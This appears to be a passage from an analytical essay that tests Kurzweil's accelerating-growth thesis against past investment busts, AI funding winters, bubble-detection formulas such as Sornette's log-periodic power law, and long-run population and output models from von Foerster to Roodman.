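Kurzweil's growth forecast failed badly. He wrote that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. American output grew by about 3.4 percent a year from 1990 to 2000, so his forecast implied about 6.8 percent in the 2000s and 13.6 percent in the 2010s. Actual growth was about 1.8 percent a year from 2000 to 2010 and 2.4 percent from 2010 to 2019. On his forecast, the economy of 2019 would have been about four times its actual size. He also mocked official pension projections as absurdly low for assuming, as he described them, that the economy would grow by 3.5 percent a year for fifty years. Growth averaged about 2.1 percent a year from 2000 to 2024.

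Productivity data support him a little more. He pointed to a quarter in 2000 when output per hour grew at a yearly rate of 5.3 percent, and read it as the steep part of an exponential curve. Productivity growth stayed high after the crash, at around 2.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2007, then fell to about 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019.

Kurzweil did much better on technology. Transistor density and internet traffic kept growing exponentially through the bust, as he would have expected, though neither grew double exponentially for long. He was clearly wrong about fibre, because he had listed communications among the technologies whose price-performance was growing double exponentially. His mistake was to infer economic growth, and then share values, from technological progress.

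Elhefnawy, a blogger, suggests that only something like Kurzweil's Singularity could have made the 1990s stock boom a winning bet. The value of American shares rose from 71 percent of yearly output in 1994 to over 153 percent in 1999. If shares had kept rising at that pace for twenty years, output would have had to grow by about 20 percent a year to keep up, reaching some $700 trillion in today's money. But this overstates what buyers needed, since a buyer in 1999 could have come out ahead with much slower growth in share prices. Share values have since exceeded 153 percent of output again without output growing at anything like that rate.

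### Two slumps in AI funding

Artificial intelligence has had two long funding slumps, often called "AI winters". Nobody kept a share index of AI companies or a reliable total of spending for either period, so the damage has to be inferred from individual programmes.

The first slump in AI funding followed a series of disappointing reviews. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most American funding for it soon ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh assessment of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which then concentrated its support on a few universities. Around the same time DARPA, the American military's research agency, stopped funding open-ended AI work and cancelled a speech-understanding programme.

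The second slump also involved commercial money. In the 1980s, companies sold "expert systems", which were programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, along with special computers to run them. The market for these computers collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to do the same work for much less. DARPA cut its AI spending again in the late 1980s, and Symbolics, the best-known maker of the special computers, went bankrupt in 1993. Rapid technical progress therefore helped to cause this bust. By Nordhaus's figures, computing improved faster in 1985–95 than in any other period he measured.

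Chess is one of the few AI tasks with a continuous score. In the chess rating system, a player rated 200 points higher can expect to win about three-quarters of the points. The best programs were rated about 1,500 in the late 1960s, 2,000 in 1977, 2,250 in 1983 and 2,550 in 1989. Their ratings rose 40 to 50 points a year through the first slump and into the second. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in a match.

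Chess is a favourable example, though, because much of the gain came from faster computers, which other industries were paying for, and the researchers who built the programs needed little money by comparison. Other lines of work did stall. American research on machine translation shrank to almost nothing for over a decade. Neural networks, the approach behind most current AI, went out of fashion around 1970. In 1974 Paul Werbos described in his doctoral thesis how to train networks of several layers, by a method now known as backpropagation, but hardly anyone noticed until other researchers popularised it in 1986. An earlier start might have brought little, however, because the computers of 1974 were so slow.

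### How the firms fared and how the machines fared

In the table, "investment" means construction spending for railways and power stations, and capital spending by the industry concerned for the later cases.

| Episode | Fall in share prices | Fall in investment | Measure | Before | Around the bust | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 64% (1845–49) | 78% (1847–52) | Speed between towns, miles per hour | 8, by coach (1836) | 20 (1850) | 23 (1870) |
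| Electricity | 89% (1929–32) | Over 80% (1930–33) | Coal per kilowatt-hour, pounds | 1.7 (1929) | 1.5 (1932) | 1.3 (1940) |
| Radio | 98%, RCA (1929–32) | No total | Households with a set | Almost none (1920) | 40% (1930) | 83% (1940) |
| Chips | 78%, Nasdaq (2000–02) | About half (2000–02) | Million transistors per square millimetre | 0.19 (2000) | 0.38 (2002) | 1.1 (2004) |
| Internet traffic | 78%, Nasdaq (2000–02) | About half (2000–03) | Yearly growth | About 100% | About 100% | 50–60% (2008) |
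| Optical fibre | 99%, Corning (2000–02) | About half (2000–03) | Growth in capacity of one fibre | About 30-fold a decade | No separate figure | 10-fold in a decade |
| AI, first slump | No index | No total | Chess rating | 1,500 (late 1960s) | 2,000 (1977) | 2,250 (1983) |
| AI, second slump | No index | No total | Chess rating | 2,250 (1983) | 2,550 (1989) | Beat world champion (1997) |

The radio and traffic rows measure how widely people used a technology rather than how well it worked. No technology in the table performed worse or lost users after its bust, even where shareholders lost nearly everything. Growth in internet traffic and fibre capacity did slow.

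Technology survives these busts partly because a bankrupt railway still has its track, and a bankrupt carrier still has its cables. Creditors sell them for much less than they cost to build, to someone who can run them at a profit. WorldCom's network ended up with Verizon, and its customers mostly noticed no change. Published ideas and trained engineers also remain after the companies that paid for them fail.

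Busts halted the next round of work where progress depended on buyers or funders who had left. Power companies stopped building stations, carriers stopped ordering better fibre equipment, and one or two government agencies stopped paying for machine translation. Intel, much like the corporate laboratories of the 1930s, had its own profits to spend, and growth in transistor density didn't slow. The size of the fall in share prices is a poor guide to whether progress will slow. RCA's shares fell further than those of the power companies, yet radio thrived while improvement in power stations slowed.

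As with the cost databases, though, a technology that a bust finished off would not have a row in the table.

### Perez's account of crashes

The economist Carlota Perez argues that technological revolutions follow a pattern of crash and recovery. She counts five since the eighteenth century, beginning with the mechanised cotton mill in 1771, steam railways in 1829, cheap steel in 1875, the mass-produced car in 1908 and the microprocessor in 1971. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2024) summary of her theory, each revolution passes through two periods of 20 to 30 years. During installation, people invest heavily in start-ups and new infrastructure until a bubble forms and bursts. During deployment, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy and becomes the norm.

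The crash and the recession after it separate the two periods. Perez (2012), in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, describes this transition as a swing from an economy led by finance to one guided by production. In her view, the recession lasts until governments create the regulations and markets that let the installed technology spread, which can happen quickly or take a long time.

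Perez's theory fits Kurzweil's view better than most, since it treats busts as a stage in a technology's success. But it directly contradicts Jurvetson, because it holds that finance and government policy decide when a technology spreads. It also doesn't support the idea that technological revolutions are speeding up. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the time between major shifts in technology was halving every decade. The gaps between the starting dates of Perez's five revolutions are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. She chose the dates by judgement, so they can't refute him, but they don't show acceleration.

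The four cases fit Perez's scheme unevenly. British railways fit it best, because they became a national network after 1850, during the long Victorian boom. The scheme fits the period around 1929 poorly. Factories had largely adopted electric motors before the crash, and radio spread fastest during the Depression, although under the scheme it should have spread only after the institutional settlement that follows a crash. Perez assigns electricity to the earlier revolution of 1875 and ties the crash of 1929 to cars and mass production, which accounts for the early adoption of electric motors but not for the timing of radio.

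The current revolution is the hardest to place. Perez's 2002 book took the dot-com crash as the turning point. After the financial crisis, *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (Perez, 2009) treated the two crashes as two stages of a single equivalent of 1929. In March 2019 she wrote on Twitter, "I see the present as the 1930s" (reproduced by Stratechery). A turning point that began in 2000 had by then lasted almost twenty years, about as long as a whole period is supposed to take. If the recession can be as long as governments make it, the theory can fit nearly any sequence of events after a crash, and forecasters can't use it to predict when the recovery will start.

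### Whether manias pay for useful overbuilding

Some writers go further than Perez and regard manias as a good, or even necessary, way to fund technology. Didier Sornette, a physicist known for equations meant to detect bubbles in advance, and the historian Monika Gisler developed this idea, which they call the social bubble hypothesis in *Bubbles Everywhere in Human Affairs*. In their account, enthusiasts reinforce one another's confidence until they commit far more to a project than an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits would justify. Since nobody can calculate the returns on a radically new technology, ordinary caution would leave it unbuilt.

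Gisler and colleagues (2011), in *Innovation as a social bubble*, tested this on the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, from the mid-1980s to 2000. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber make a similar case in *Boom* (2024), with examples that include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Bitcoin. They add that a new technology often needs many complementary parts, and no company wants to build one part if the others may never appear. In a mania, companies believe the other parts are coming, so they all build at the same time, which partly makes the belief true.

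The fibre glut is the best evidence that an investment mania can benefit the public. Carriers lost money but left a surplus of cable that made long-distance data cheap for years, and services that send a lot of data, such as online video, grew by using it. Odlyzko judges that the railway mania was a disaster for investors but left the country with a network "of great utility". In both cases the public received benefits that the builders could not collect, and economists expect private investors to neglect investments of this kind.

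The first serious objection is that railways, the moon landing and the human genome are all cases that worked. Tulip bulbs, the South Sea Company and American mortgages before 2008 had manias too, and penicillin spread across the world without one. Showing that manias help would require listing booms before knowing how they ended and comparing them with technologies that grew without a boom. Gisler and Sornette's *Testing the Social Bubble Hypothesis* studied FuturICT, a bid for one of the European Union's largest research grants, while it was running between 2010 and 2013. The bid attracted a large following but failed to win the grant. That failure makes it useful evidence, but it is a single case.

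The definition of a bubble is also broad enough to include the Human Genome Project, which had no share price and no crash, and governments paid for much of it. If any unusually strong commitment counts as a bubble, the claim that great projects need bubbles means little more than that they need commitment.

Investment manias also waste money. According to Odlyzko (2016), the British economist Mark Casson designed an alternative railway network for Britain that would have provided equivalent service with 13,000 miles of line rather than the 20,000 that existed in 1914. Much of the excess dates from the railway booms of the 1830s and 1840s. Casson had hindsight, and no Victorian planner could have matched his design. But the comparison shows that a mania can build a useful network whose poor layout lasts. European phone companies spent their €100 billion on licences, which moved money to governments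 without building anything. Investors put more than $25 billion into clean-energy start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it. Solar panels did get cheaper, but mainly because governments subsidised their use and manufacturers learned to make them at scale.

Investors also tend to draw the wrong lessons from manias. Britain's railway mania of the 1830s was about half the size of the famous one in the 1840s. Share prices collapsed then too, but the lines opened and made profits, and within a few years people thought investors had lost their nerve too soon. Odlyzko traces the delusions of the 1840s to that experience. Critics repeated warnings that had already been wrong once, and investors who had seen railways survive a crash took that as evidence that they could trust the next forecast.

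## Fitting bubble equations to markets and to history

Share prices sometimes rise at an accelerating rate for years, and such rises usually end badly. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who writes about nanotechnology, used this pattern to argue against the Singularity in *Singularity or Bust*, a Foresight Institute essay from around 2009. He wrote that nearly every real mechanism of growth is exponential. Growth goes faster than exponentially when something from outside adds to it, as when investors herd into a share.

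Hall had argued for years that this would happen to AI. Once the programs became useful enough, mainstream investors would pour in money and growth would speed up. On a logarithmic chart, the speed-up could be a curve joining two straight lines, from a slower exponential to a faster one. But he pointed out that in markets such curves usually mark bubbles and seldom lead to a faster steady rate. He asked whether accelerating growth in AI or nanotechnology would be a bubble or a lasting shift to a faster rate.

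The objection applies to Kurzweil's original claim even if his data are perfect, because he claims that computing followed the same growth curve that signals trouble in a market. Buyers responding to past gains can produce that curve. Suppose a share worth 100 rises by 10 percent in a year because the company did well. People notice the gain and buy the share, which pushes it up by 15 percent the next year. The bigger gain attracts more buyers, so the share rises by 22.5 percent in the third year, 34 percent in the fourth and 51 percent in the fifth. It now costs 312, while steady growth of 10 percent would have taken it to 161.

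The growth rate in this example rises by half every year, so the price grows double exponentially, as Kurzweil said computing did. If the growth rate rose in proportion to the price, growth would be hyperbolic. Neither kind of growth can go on for long, since buyers eventually run out of money.

### The log-periodic power law

Didier Sornette, the physicist behind the social bubble hypothesis, and several colleagues turned this idea into a formula for share prices during a bubble, the log-periodic power law:

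ln p(t) = A + B(tc − t)^m + C(tc − t)^m cos(ω ln(tc − t) − φ)

Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, derive the model from two kinds of trader. Some imitate each other, which makes a simultaneous rush to sell more likely as time passes. The others are rational and stay invested only if the expected gain covers the risk of a crash. If a crash would take 20 percent off the price and has a 5 percent chance of happening this month, the price must rise by about 1 percent to keep them invested. When the chance reaches 25 percent, the price must rise by about 5 percent. In this model, prices accelerate because a crash is becoming more likely.

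The terms of the formula do the following:

- p(t) is the expected price at time t, and tc is the critical time, when the bubble ends.
- A is the logarithm of the price at tc, if the bubble lasts that long.
- B(tc − t)^m is the accelerating trend. B is negative, so this term holds the price below its final level by an amount that shrinks to zero at tc. With m between 0 and 1, it shrinks ever faster.
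- The last term adds waves around the trend. C sets their size, φ shifts them in time, and ω sets how quickly one follows another. At a typical ω of 6.4, each wave lasts a little over a third as long as the one before, so waves of 27, 10 and 4 months might precede the end.

For example, if m = 0.33 and B = −0.5, with time measured in years, the waves left out and a price of 100 at tc, the price is 45 four years before tc. It is 61 one year before, 73 three months before and 87 one week before.

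Sornette and his colleagues require m to be above zero so that the price stays finite at tc, where only its growth rate becomes infinite. The daily risk of a crash peaks at tc, but the total risk up to that date stays below 100 percent, so a bubble can also end without a crash. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) therefore treat tc as the most probable date for the end of the bubble, whether in a crash or in a levelling off. The formula does not cover what happens after tc.

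### How well the formula has worked

Hall was impressed by the formula's record, which by his account included the American housing bubble and the fall in Chinese shares in 2009. He also quoted its most ambitious test, from *A Consistent Model of 'Explosive' Financial Bubbles With Mean-Reversing Residuals* (2009). Lin, Ren and Sornette fitted the formula to 563 overlapping stretches of the S&P 500 index, each about three years long, from January 1950 to November 2008. They counted a stretch as a bubble only if m, ω and C fell within ranges known from earlier bubbles and tc lay less than a year ahead.

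Fourteen stretches, about 2.5 percent, qualified. All ended in 1987, 1994, 1997, 1998 or 1999, and Lin and colleagues say each preceded a well-known crash. They also generated 2,000 artificial price series from a standard statistical model of the index that contains no bubbles. At most 0.2 percent of those qualified.

Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, checked the claim about well-known crashes. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 15 percent within 12 weeks and found 12 in the period. Only two, in 1987 and 1998, were among the five claimed for the test. None of the fourteen stretches came shortly before the long declines that began in 1973 and 2007, although both roughly halved the index. The result depends heavily on the choice of window. When Lin and colleagues chose the dates themselves, a fit to data from December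 2004 to July 2007 gave a tc in October 2007, the month the market peaked.

Sornette and his colleagues answer part of this by applying the formula only to crashes that develop within a bubble. They attribute the rest to outside news. In one of their samples of 49 extreme falls, 25 were of the first kind.

The end date, tc, is the weakest part of the forecast. Brée and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial series from the formula and added noise like that of the Hong Kong market before its 1987 crash. The error in tc estimated from a single series had a standard deviation of about half the time remaining. If the true end is six months away, the 95 percent range for the estimate runs from today to a year from now. The error should be larger for real prices, which may not follow the formula.

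Brée and Joseph (2010), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, examined 11 crashes in Hong Kong between 1970 and 2008 and found that the best fits had the expected values of m and ω for seven of them. They also found that the curves in 18 of 30 published fits slope downward at some point. That contradicts the model's mechanism, because a falling expected price would imply a negative chance of a crash. Sornette and colleagues call the point "well taken and convincing", though they suggest that some bubbles may work differently. Ruling out such curves does not make the forecasts reliable. Brée and Joseph cite a study of the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000 in which this rule, combined with a limit on ω, identified only 65 of the 229 periods followed by a crash within a year.

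Even the waves may be unnecessary. Lin and colleagues found that American stock prices from 1984 to 1987 supported their model about 150 times more strongly than a random walk with drift, but a version without waves did slightly better. An earlier test by Chang and Feigenbaum had favoured the random walk. Lin and colleagues reproduced that result, then reversed it by assuming that deviations from the curve fade over time. For technology costs, by contrast, Farmer and Lafond found that a model with permanent shocks forecast better than a fixed line.

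Researchers also dispute how early the signal appears. James Feigenbaum found that the evidence for waves before the 1987 crash disappears without the last year of data. Sornette and Johansen, in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, reply that it is naive to discard the data closest to the critical point. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it is little help to anyone who wants a warning more than a year ahead.

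Forecasts published in advance are better evidence than fits to old crashes. In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues doubted that there had been enough crashes to test the theory. According to Brée and Joseph, the paper reported two advance predictions, one of which came true. Woodard and colleagues later ran a more careful trial. In November 2010 they sealed a list of 27 supposed bubbles, with likely end dates for 25, and published it six months later. They gave 15 of the 25 end dates the highest rating on a scale they describe as "somewhat subjective".

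Most of the 27 assets had a sharp correction within three days of the last price in the analysis, so the 15 successes are closer to one event than to 15 separate ones. One top-scoring forecast was for the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. It dipped briefly that November, and by the end of 2025 it was more than ten times as high.

The formula seems to identify periods of unusual growth more often than chance would. It predicts dates poorly, and a positive result doesn't mean the gains will disappear.

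### Tests on AI shares

Researchers have tested the AI boom for a bubble, with mixed results. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) applies a standard test for explosive prices to the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq Composite from 1975 to 2025. The test checks whether the logarithm of the price grows exponentially rather than following a random walk. It detected no explosive episode between 2020 and 2025, even though the index nearly doubled between October 2022 and early 2025.

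A broad index can hide what happens to a few companies. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) compares the Nasdaq, which roughly doubled over 2020–25, with Nvidia, Broadcom and Tesla, which rose several times over, and describes their rise as suggestive of a bubble. But the standard test assumes that price shocks stay about the same size, and Nvidia's and Broadcom's large swings come in clusters, so the test can indicate explosive growth when prices are only unusually volatile.

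*Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025) extends the log-periodic formula with measures of hype and investor sentiment. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) argues that this suits AI, where hype affects hiring, venture funding and purchasing as well as share prices, but that such a model can fit past episodes too closely and its results depend on which of those episodes are labelled as bubbles.

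All these tests depend on how a bubble is defined, which matters for Hall's question. Economists usually define a bubble as a price above an asset's fundamental value, which nobody can observe directly. Sornette and his colleagues avoid this problem by defining a bubble as growth faster than exponential. That works if fundamental value never grows so fast, but Kurzweil claims that in technology it does. If he were right, shares in the companies that benefit could accelerate for good reasons and still fit the formula for a bubble. So the formula can't show whether accelerating technology is a bubble, because it counts all faster-than-exponential growth as one.

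### A critical date for world history

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, applied the same mathematics to estimates of world population and output since the year 0 and to six share indices, including a version of the Dow Jones that goes back to 1790. All had grown faster than exponentially. With waves included, the best fit gave a critical date of 2056 for population and 2053 for the Dow. Their final estimate was 2052, give or take ten years.

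That range includes 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, but Johansen and Sornette expect the present era of accelerating growth to end at the critical date. Their fit to population rises to infinity then, which they call "clearly impossible on a finite Earth". They think invention cannot postpone the date because it is part of what drives the acceleration. Their scenarios for what follows include a severe recession on an exhausted planet, a smooth move to a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and a new round of growth through the colonisation of other planets.

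The range of ten years is too narrow. It comes from refitting the population formula to eight versions of the same data, each with a few points added or removed, and one version disagreed. Brée and colleagues criticise this way of measuring uncertainty in market forecasts, because refitting nearly the same data shows only how sensitive the fit is to small changes in the data. Fits without waves give critical dates of 2078 for population and 2067 and 2068 for the two main American share indices. For world output, critical dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 all fitted satisfactorily.

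Population growth had also been slowing since 1970, three decades before Johansen and Sornette published. They reply that friction rounds off every real singularity, and that 80 years is only 4 percent of the period they studied. This may be right, but then both acceleration and slowdown support the theory.

The argument from markets doesn't carry over to history either. In the market model, prices accelerate because rational investors demand higher returns for bearing the risk of a crash, but nobody holds world population as an investment. Johansen and Sornette explain the similar curve in history by a different mechanism, in which a larger population invents ways to support still more people.

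Their formula forecast that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. Forecasts of this size were fashionable at the time, and Elhefnawy lists the same round numbers among the signs of euphoria in the 1990s. The Dow passed 36,000 in November 2021 and 40,000 in May 2024, and it ended 2025 at about 48,000. Over the twentieth century it had risen from 66 to 11,497, or 5.3 percent a year. Exponential growth at that rate would have reached 36,000 in early 2022, 40,000 in early 2024 and about 44,000 by the end of 2025, so a constant growth rate predicted the index clearly better than their accelerating curve did.

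Another weakness of the fit as evidence about busts is that it treats slumps as waves around a fixed curve to which the series always returns. It therefore assumes that busts cause only temporary dips, which Kurzweil would need to show.

### Telling a boom in progress from a lasting speed-up

Share prices rest on expectations and can collapse in a day, whereas machines and know-how outlasted the crashes of past manias. This is a good answer to the crudest version of the objection but not to Hall's, because he attributes the acceleration to money, which can be withdrawn.

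When a boom ends, the technology keeps its gains but improves more slowly. Suppose a technology improves by 30 percent a year, and a boom raises this to 100 percent a year for five years. When the money runs out, the old rate returns, but the technology keeps the boom's whole 32-fold gain. A forecaster who extended the boom's rate for another ten years would expect a further 1,024-fold improvement, but the actual improvement would be about 14-fold.

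While a boom continues, a chart of performance can't distinguish a speed-up that depends on boom spending from a lasting one. Progress per unit of research input is a more useful measure. If an industry spends $1 billion a year and its technology doubles every two years, it gets half a doubling per billion dollars. If a boom raises spending to $4 billion a year and the technology then doubles every year, it gets only a quarter of a doubling per billion. Each dollar now achieves less, and the speed-up will probably end when the extra spending does. If the pace had doubled while spending stayed at $1 billion, the acceleration would come from the technology itself, and a crash in share prices would do it much less harm. The test should measure progress by speed rather than price-performance, which booms distort.

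The source of funding also matters, since companies that pay for research from their own profits have kept it up through busts better than those that depend on investors. Sales figures alone can hide this dependence, because companies in a boom buy from one another. In 2000, many customers of the telecommunications carriers were internet start-ups funded by investors, and they stopped ordering when the funding ended.

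## Population and output over thousands of years

Growth in world population and output sped up over most of the past ten thousand years, and economists have an explanation based on a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, and better ideas, such as new crops and ploughs, make it possible to feed more people. Everyone can use an idea once one person has had it, so a larger population gains more from each invention. If this is right, long-run growth accelerates by itself, and past plagues, invasions and collapses show how a severe bust affects it.

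### How a setback moves the date

Let y be the size of the population or the economy. The feedback between people and ideas can be written as

dy/dt = a × y^(1+b)

Dividing by y gives a growth rate of a × y^b. With b = 0 growth is exponential, and with b = 1 it is hyperbolic in the simplest way. For any b above zero, with y₀ as the starting size, the solution is

1/y^b = 1/y₀^b − a × b × t

The left side falls by the same amount every year. It reaches zero, and y reaches infinity, when t = 1/(a × b × y₀^b). Since a × y₀^b is the growth rate at the start, the time left from then is 1/(b × that growth rate). At 2 percent a year with b = 1, that is 50 years.

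With a, b and y₀ all equal to 1, the equation becomes dy/dt = y², and y reaches infinity at time 1. At time 0.5, y is 2. Suppose a disaster then destroys 30 percent of it, leaving 1.4. The time left is 1/1.4, or about 0.71, so y still reaches infinity, but at about 1.21 instead of 1.

The undamaged series passed 1.4 at time 0.29, and after the disaster the damaged series repeats its path from that point, 0.21 later. As with the lasting loss described earlier, the delay stays constant, but here the shortfall grows because a smaller population also grows more slowly. By time 0.9 the undamaged series would be at 10 and the damaged one at 3.2.

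Early disasters delay the date more than late ones. When b = 1, a 30 percent loss lengthens the remaining wait by 43 percent, which is about 430 years if the date is 1,000 years away and about four years if it is 10 years away.

### Doomsday on a Friday

The best-known use of this equation is *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* explains that the best-fitting b was about 1 and that the formula gave an infinite population on 13 November 2026. That date is a Friday and von Foerster's birthday, and later researchers have assumed that he was joking.

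The formula did well for three decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that it came closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and Willms notes that population was still slightly ahead of it in 1994. Population then fell far behind it. The formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, when the actual number was 7.8 billion. A little over 8 billion people were alive when the predicted date passed.

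### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues offered little economic reasoning. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied it by combining two old assumptions.

The first assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, who held that population grows until incomes fall back to subsistence. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less food than the one before, and better technology eventually supports more people at the same income. If land earns a third of output, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people. The second assumption is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the equation above with b = 1.

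Kremer tested this on estimates for 37 periods since one million BC. Yearly population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people, and the fitted growth rate at zero population was close to zero, as the model requires. When he estimated b from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4. Starting from the 1960 population of 3 billion, his main estimate implies that population would become infinite around 2023, close to von Foerster's date.

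Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500 their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their land areas, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Five regions is a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides size, but this evidence doesn't depend on guesses about ancient population growth.

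The smallest islands also show how a setback could prevent a singularity. Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer notes that if societies forget technology as well as invent it, some paths lead to extinction. If forgetting changes the earlier equation to dy/dt = y² − 0.5y, for example, y still grows to infinity when it starts above 0.5 but shrinks towards zero when it starts below. A disaster that pushes y below 0.5 would then end the acceleration permanently. Kremer thinks this matters little for the world as a whole.

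### Rome, the Mongols and the Black Death

The table gives Kremer's population estimates, with growth rates averaged over longer periods than his.

| Period | World population, millions | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–200 BC | 50 to 150 | 0.14% |
| 200 BC–AD 200 | 150 to 190 | 0.06% |
| 200–400 | 190 to 190 | 0% |
| 400–1000 | 190 to 265 | 0.06% |
| 1000–1200 | 265 to 360 | 0.15% |
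| 1200–1400 | 360 to 350 | −0.01% |
| 1400–1600 | 350 to 545 | 0.22% |
| 1600–1650 | 545 to 545 | 0% |
| 1650–1800 | 545 to 900 | 0.33% |

The growth rate seems to have fallen in the centuries around the fall of Rome. Growth more than halved after 200 BC, stopped while the empire declined, and did not return to its old rate until about AD 1000. The slowdown lasted about 1,200 years, and then growth began accelerating again.

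World population totals understate the disasters of the late Middle Ages. The Mongol conquests cut China's population from 115 million to 86 million, and the Black Death killed a third of Europe's people. The world total was flat in the thirteenth century and fell only 3 percent in the fourteenth, because other regions grew and because estimates a century apart miss the worst years. World population grew faster in the fifteenth century than in any earlier one.

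Kremer's model can explain that rebound. The plague killed people but left most of their technology intact, so the survivors had more land each and could raise larger families until population returned to the level the technology could feed. The worked example above shrinks the whole system at once, so it overstates the harm of a plague. The lasting harm would be the loss of ideas because fewer people were alive to have them.

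These disasters weaken Kremer's result only a little. Under an ordinary significance test, population no longer significantly predicts its own growth rate if his data end during Rome's decline, after the Mongols and the plague, or in 1600–1650. Under a test better suited to trending data, the relationship is significant at those dates too.

Estimates of output are less help, because nobody measured output at the time. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, found that between 1820 and the Second World War population grew faster when income per person was higher, and he used that relationship to infer earlier incomes from population growth. By his preferred figures, world output rose 11 percent between 1340 and 1400, across the Black Death. Under his alternative assumption that income per person stayed constant before 1500, output fell 5 percent. These estimates therefore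 don't settle whether the Black Death was an economic bust for the world.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits a modified version of De Long's series, covering two million years, with three periods of steady exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. World output multiplied by a few hundred in each period, and it grew about a hundred times faster in each than in the one before. On this reading, the acceleration comes from jumps in the growth rate between periods.

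The growth modes in this account have no term for shocks, so a disaster is treated as scatter around a smooth curve. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson estimates that world output doubled about every 15 years over the last century, some sixty times faster than under farming, which implies a farming-era doubling time of about 900 years. At that rate, even four centuries of stagnation after the birth of Christ meant less than half a doubling of lost growth.

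Hanson concluded that his results "weakly" suggest a new growth mode within the next century, with output doubling in days. The evidence is weak because he is extrapolating from two jumps. His model also doesn't explain why a jump happens when it does, so steady growth is compatible with a jump next year or none for a thousand years.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) included random shocks in his equation for economic growth. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC ($1.6 billion in 1990 dollars) to 2019 (about $74 trillion). In the model, growth depends on current output and a random disturbance. Each disturbance changes output and therefore all later growth, so a bad century has effects for millennia. Roodman calls the downturns in his simulations "statistical Black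 Deaths".

The shocks can shift the timing of an explosion by thousands of years. In twenty simulated histories that all start from the same point in 10,000 BC, one explodes by 3000 BC, while others have not exploded by AD 5000. Actual history mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated paths, so the fall of Rome and the Black Death look like ordinary random setbacks.

In the model, shocks can delay the explosion but hardly affect whether it happens. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way and a negligible chance that the explosion never happens. Roodman's estimate of b is about 0.55, so a 30 percent loss of output lengthens the wait by 22 percent. A loss of that size in 2019, which would have been deeper than America's in the Great Depression, would have moved the median date from 2047 to about 2053.

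That result is not very impressive, because growth in the model can stop accelerating only through a long run of bad luck. Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and calculating how likely the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

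The 2047 date depends on ignoring the recent slow growth. With b = 0.55, a curve that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but world output had grown by about 3.7 percent a year since 2000. Using the actual rate in the formula for the time left moves the date to around 2068.

Roodman takes the infinity in his model's projection as a sign that the system is unstable, not as something that will happen. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated explosive growth turned into a collapse. Growth itself would cause that kind of bust, so we can learn little about it from past recoveries from plagues and wars.

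### Are the early data good enough?

All these fits rely on estimates of ancient population, most of which are close to guesswork, Garfinkel (2020) argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Scholars' estimates mostly agree, though one for around 5000 BC is eight times higher than the rest. De Long himself warned that such agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

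Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he argues that a single jump from slow to fast growth explains the evidence at least as well as ten thousand years of smooth acceleration. The archaeological data he considered most reliable were, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. He also suspects that Kremer's model overstates the role of invention in growth before modern times.

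Changing a single population estimate can reverse the apparent trend in growth. In Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061 percent a year from AD 1 to 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the population in AD 1 was actually 255 million instead of 170 million, the rates were 0.042 and 0.034 percent, so growth slowed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Garfinkel, thinks errors in the estimates could easily be larger than that.

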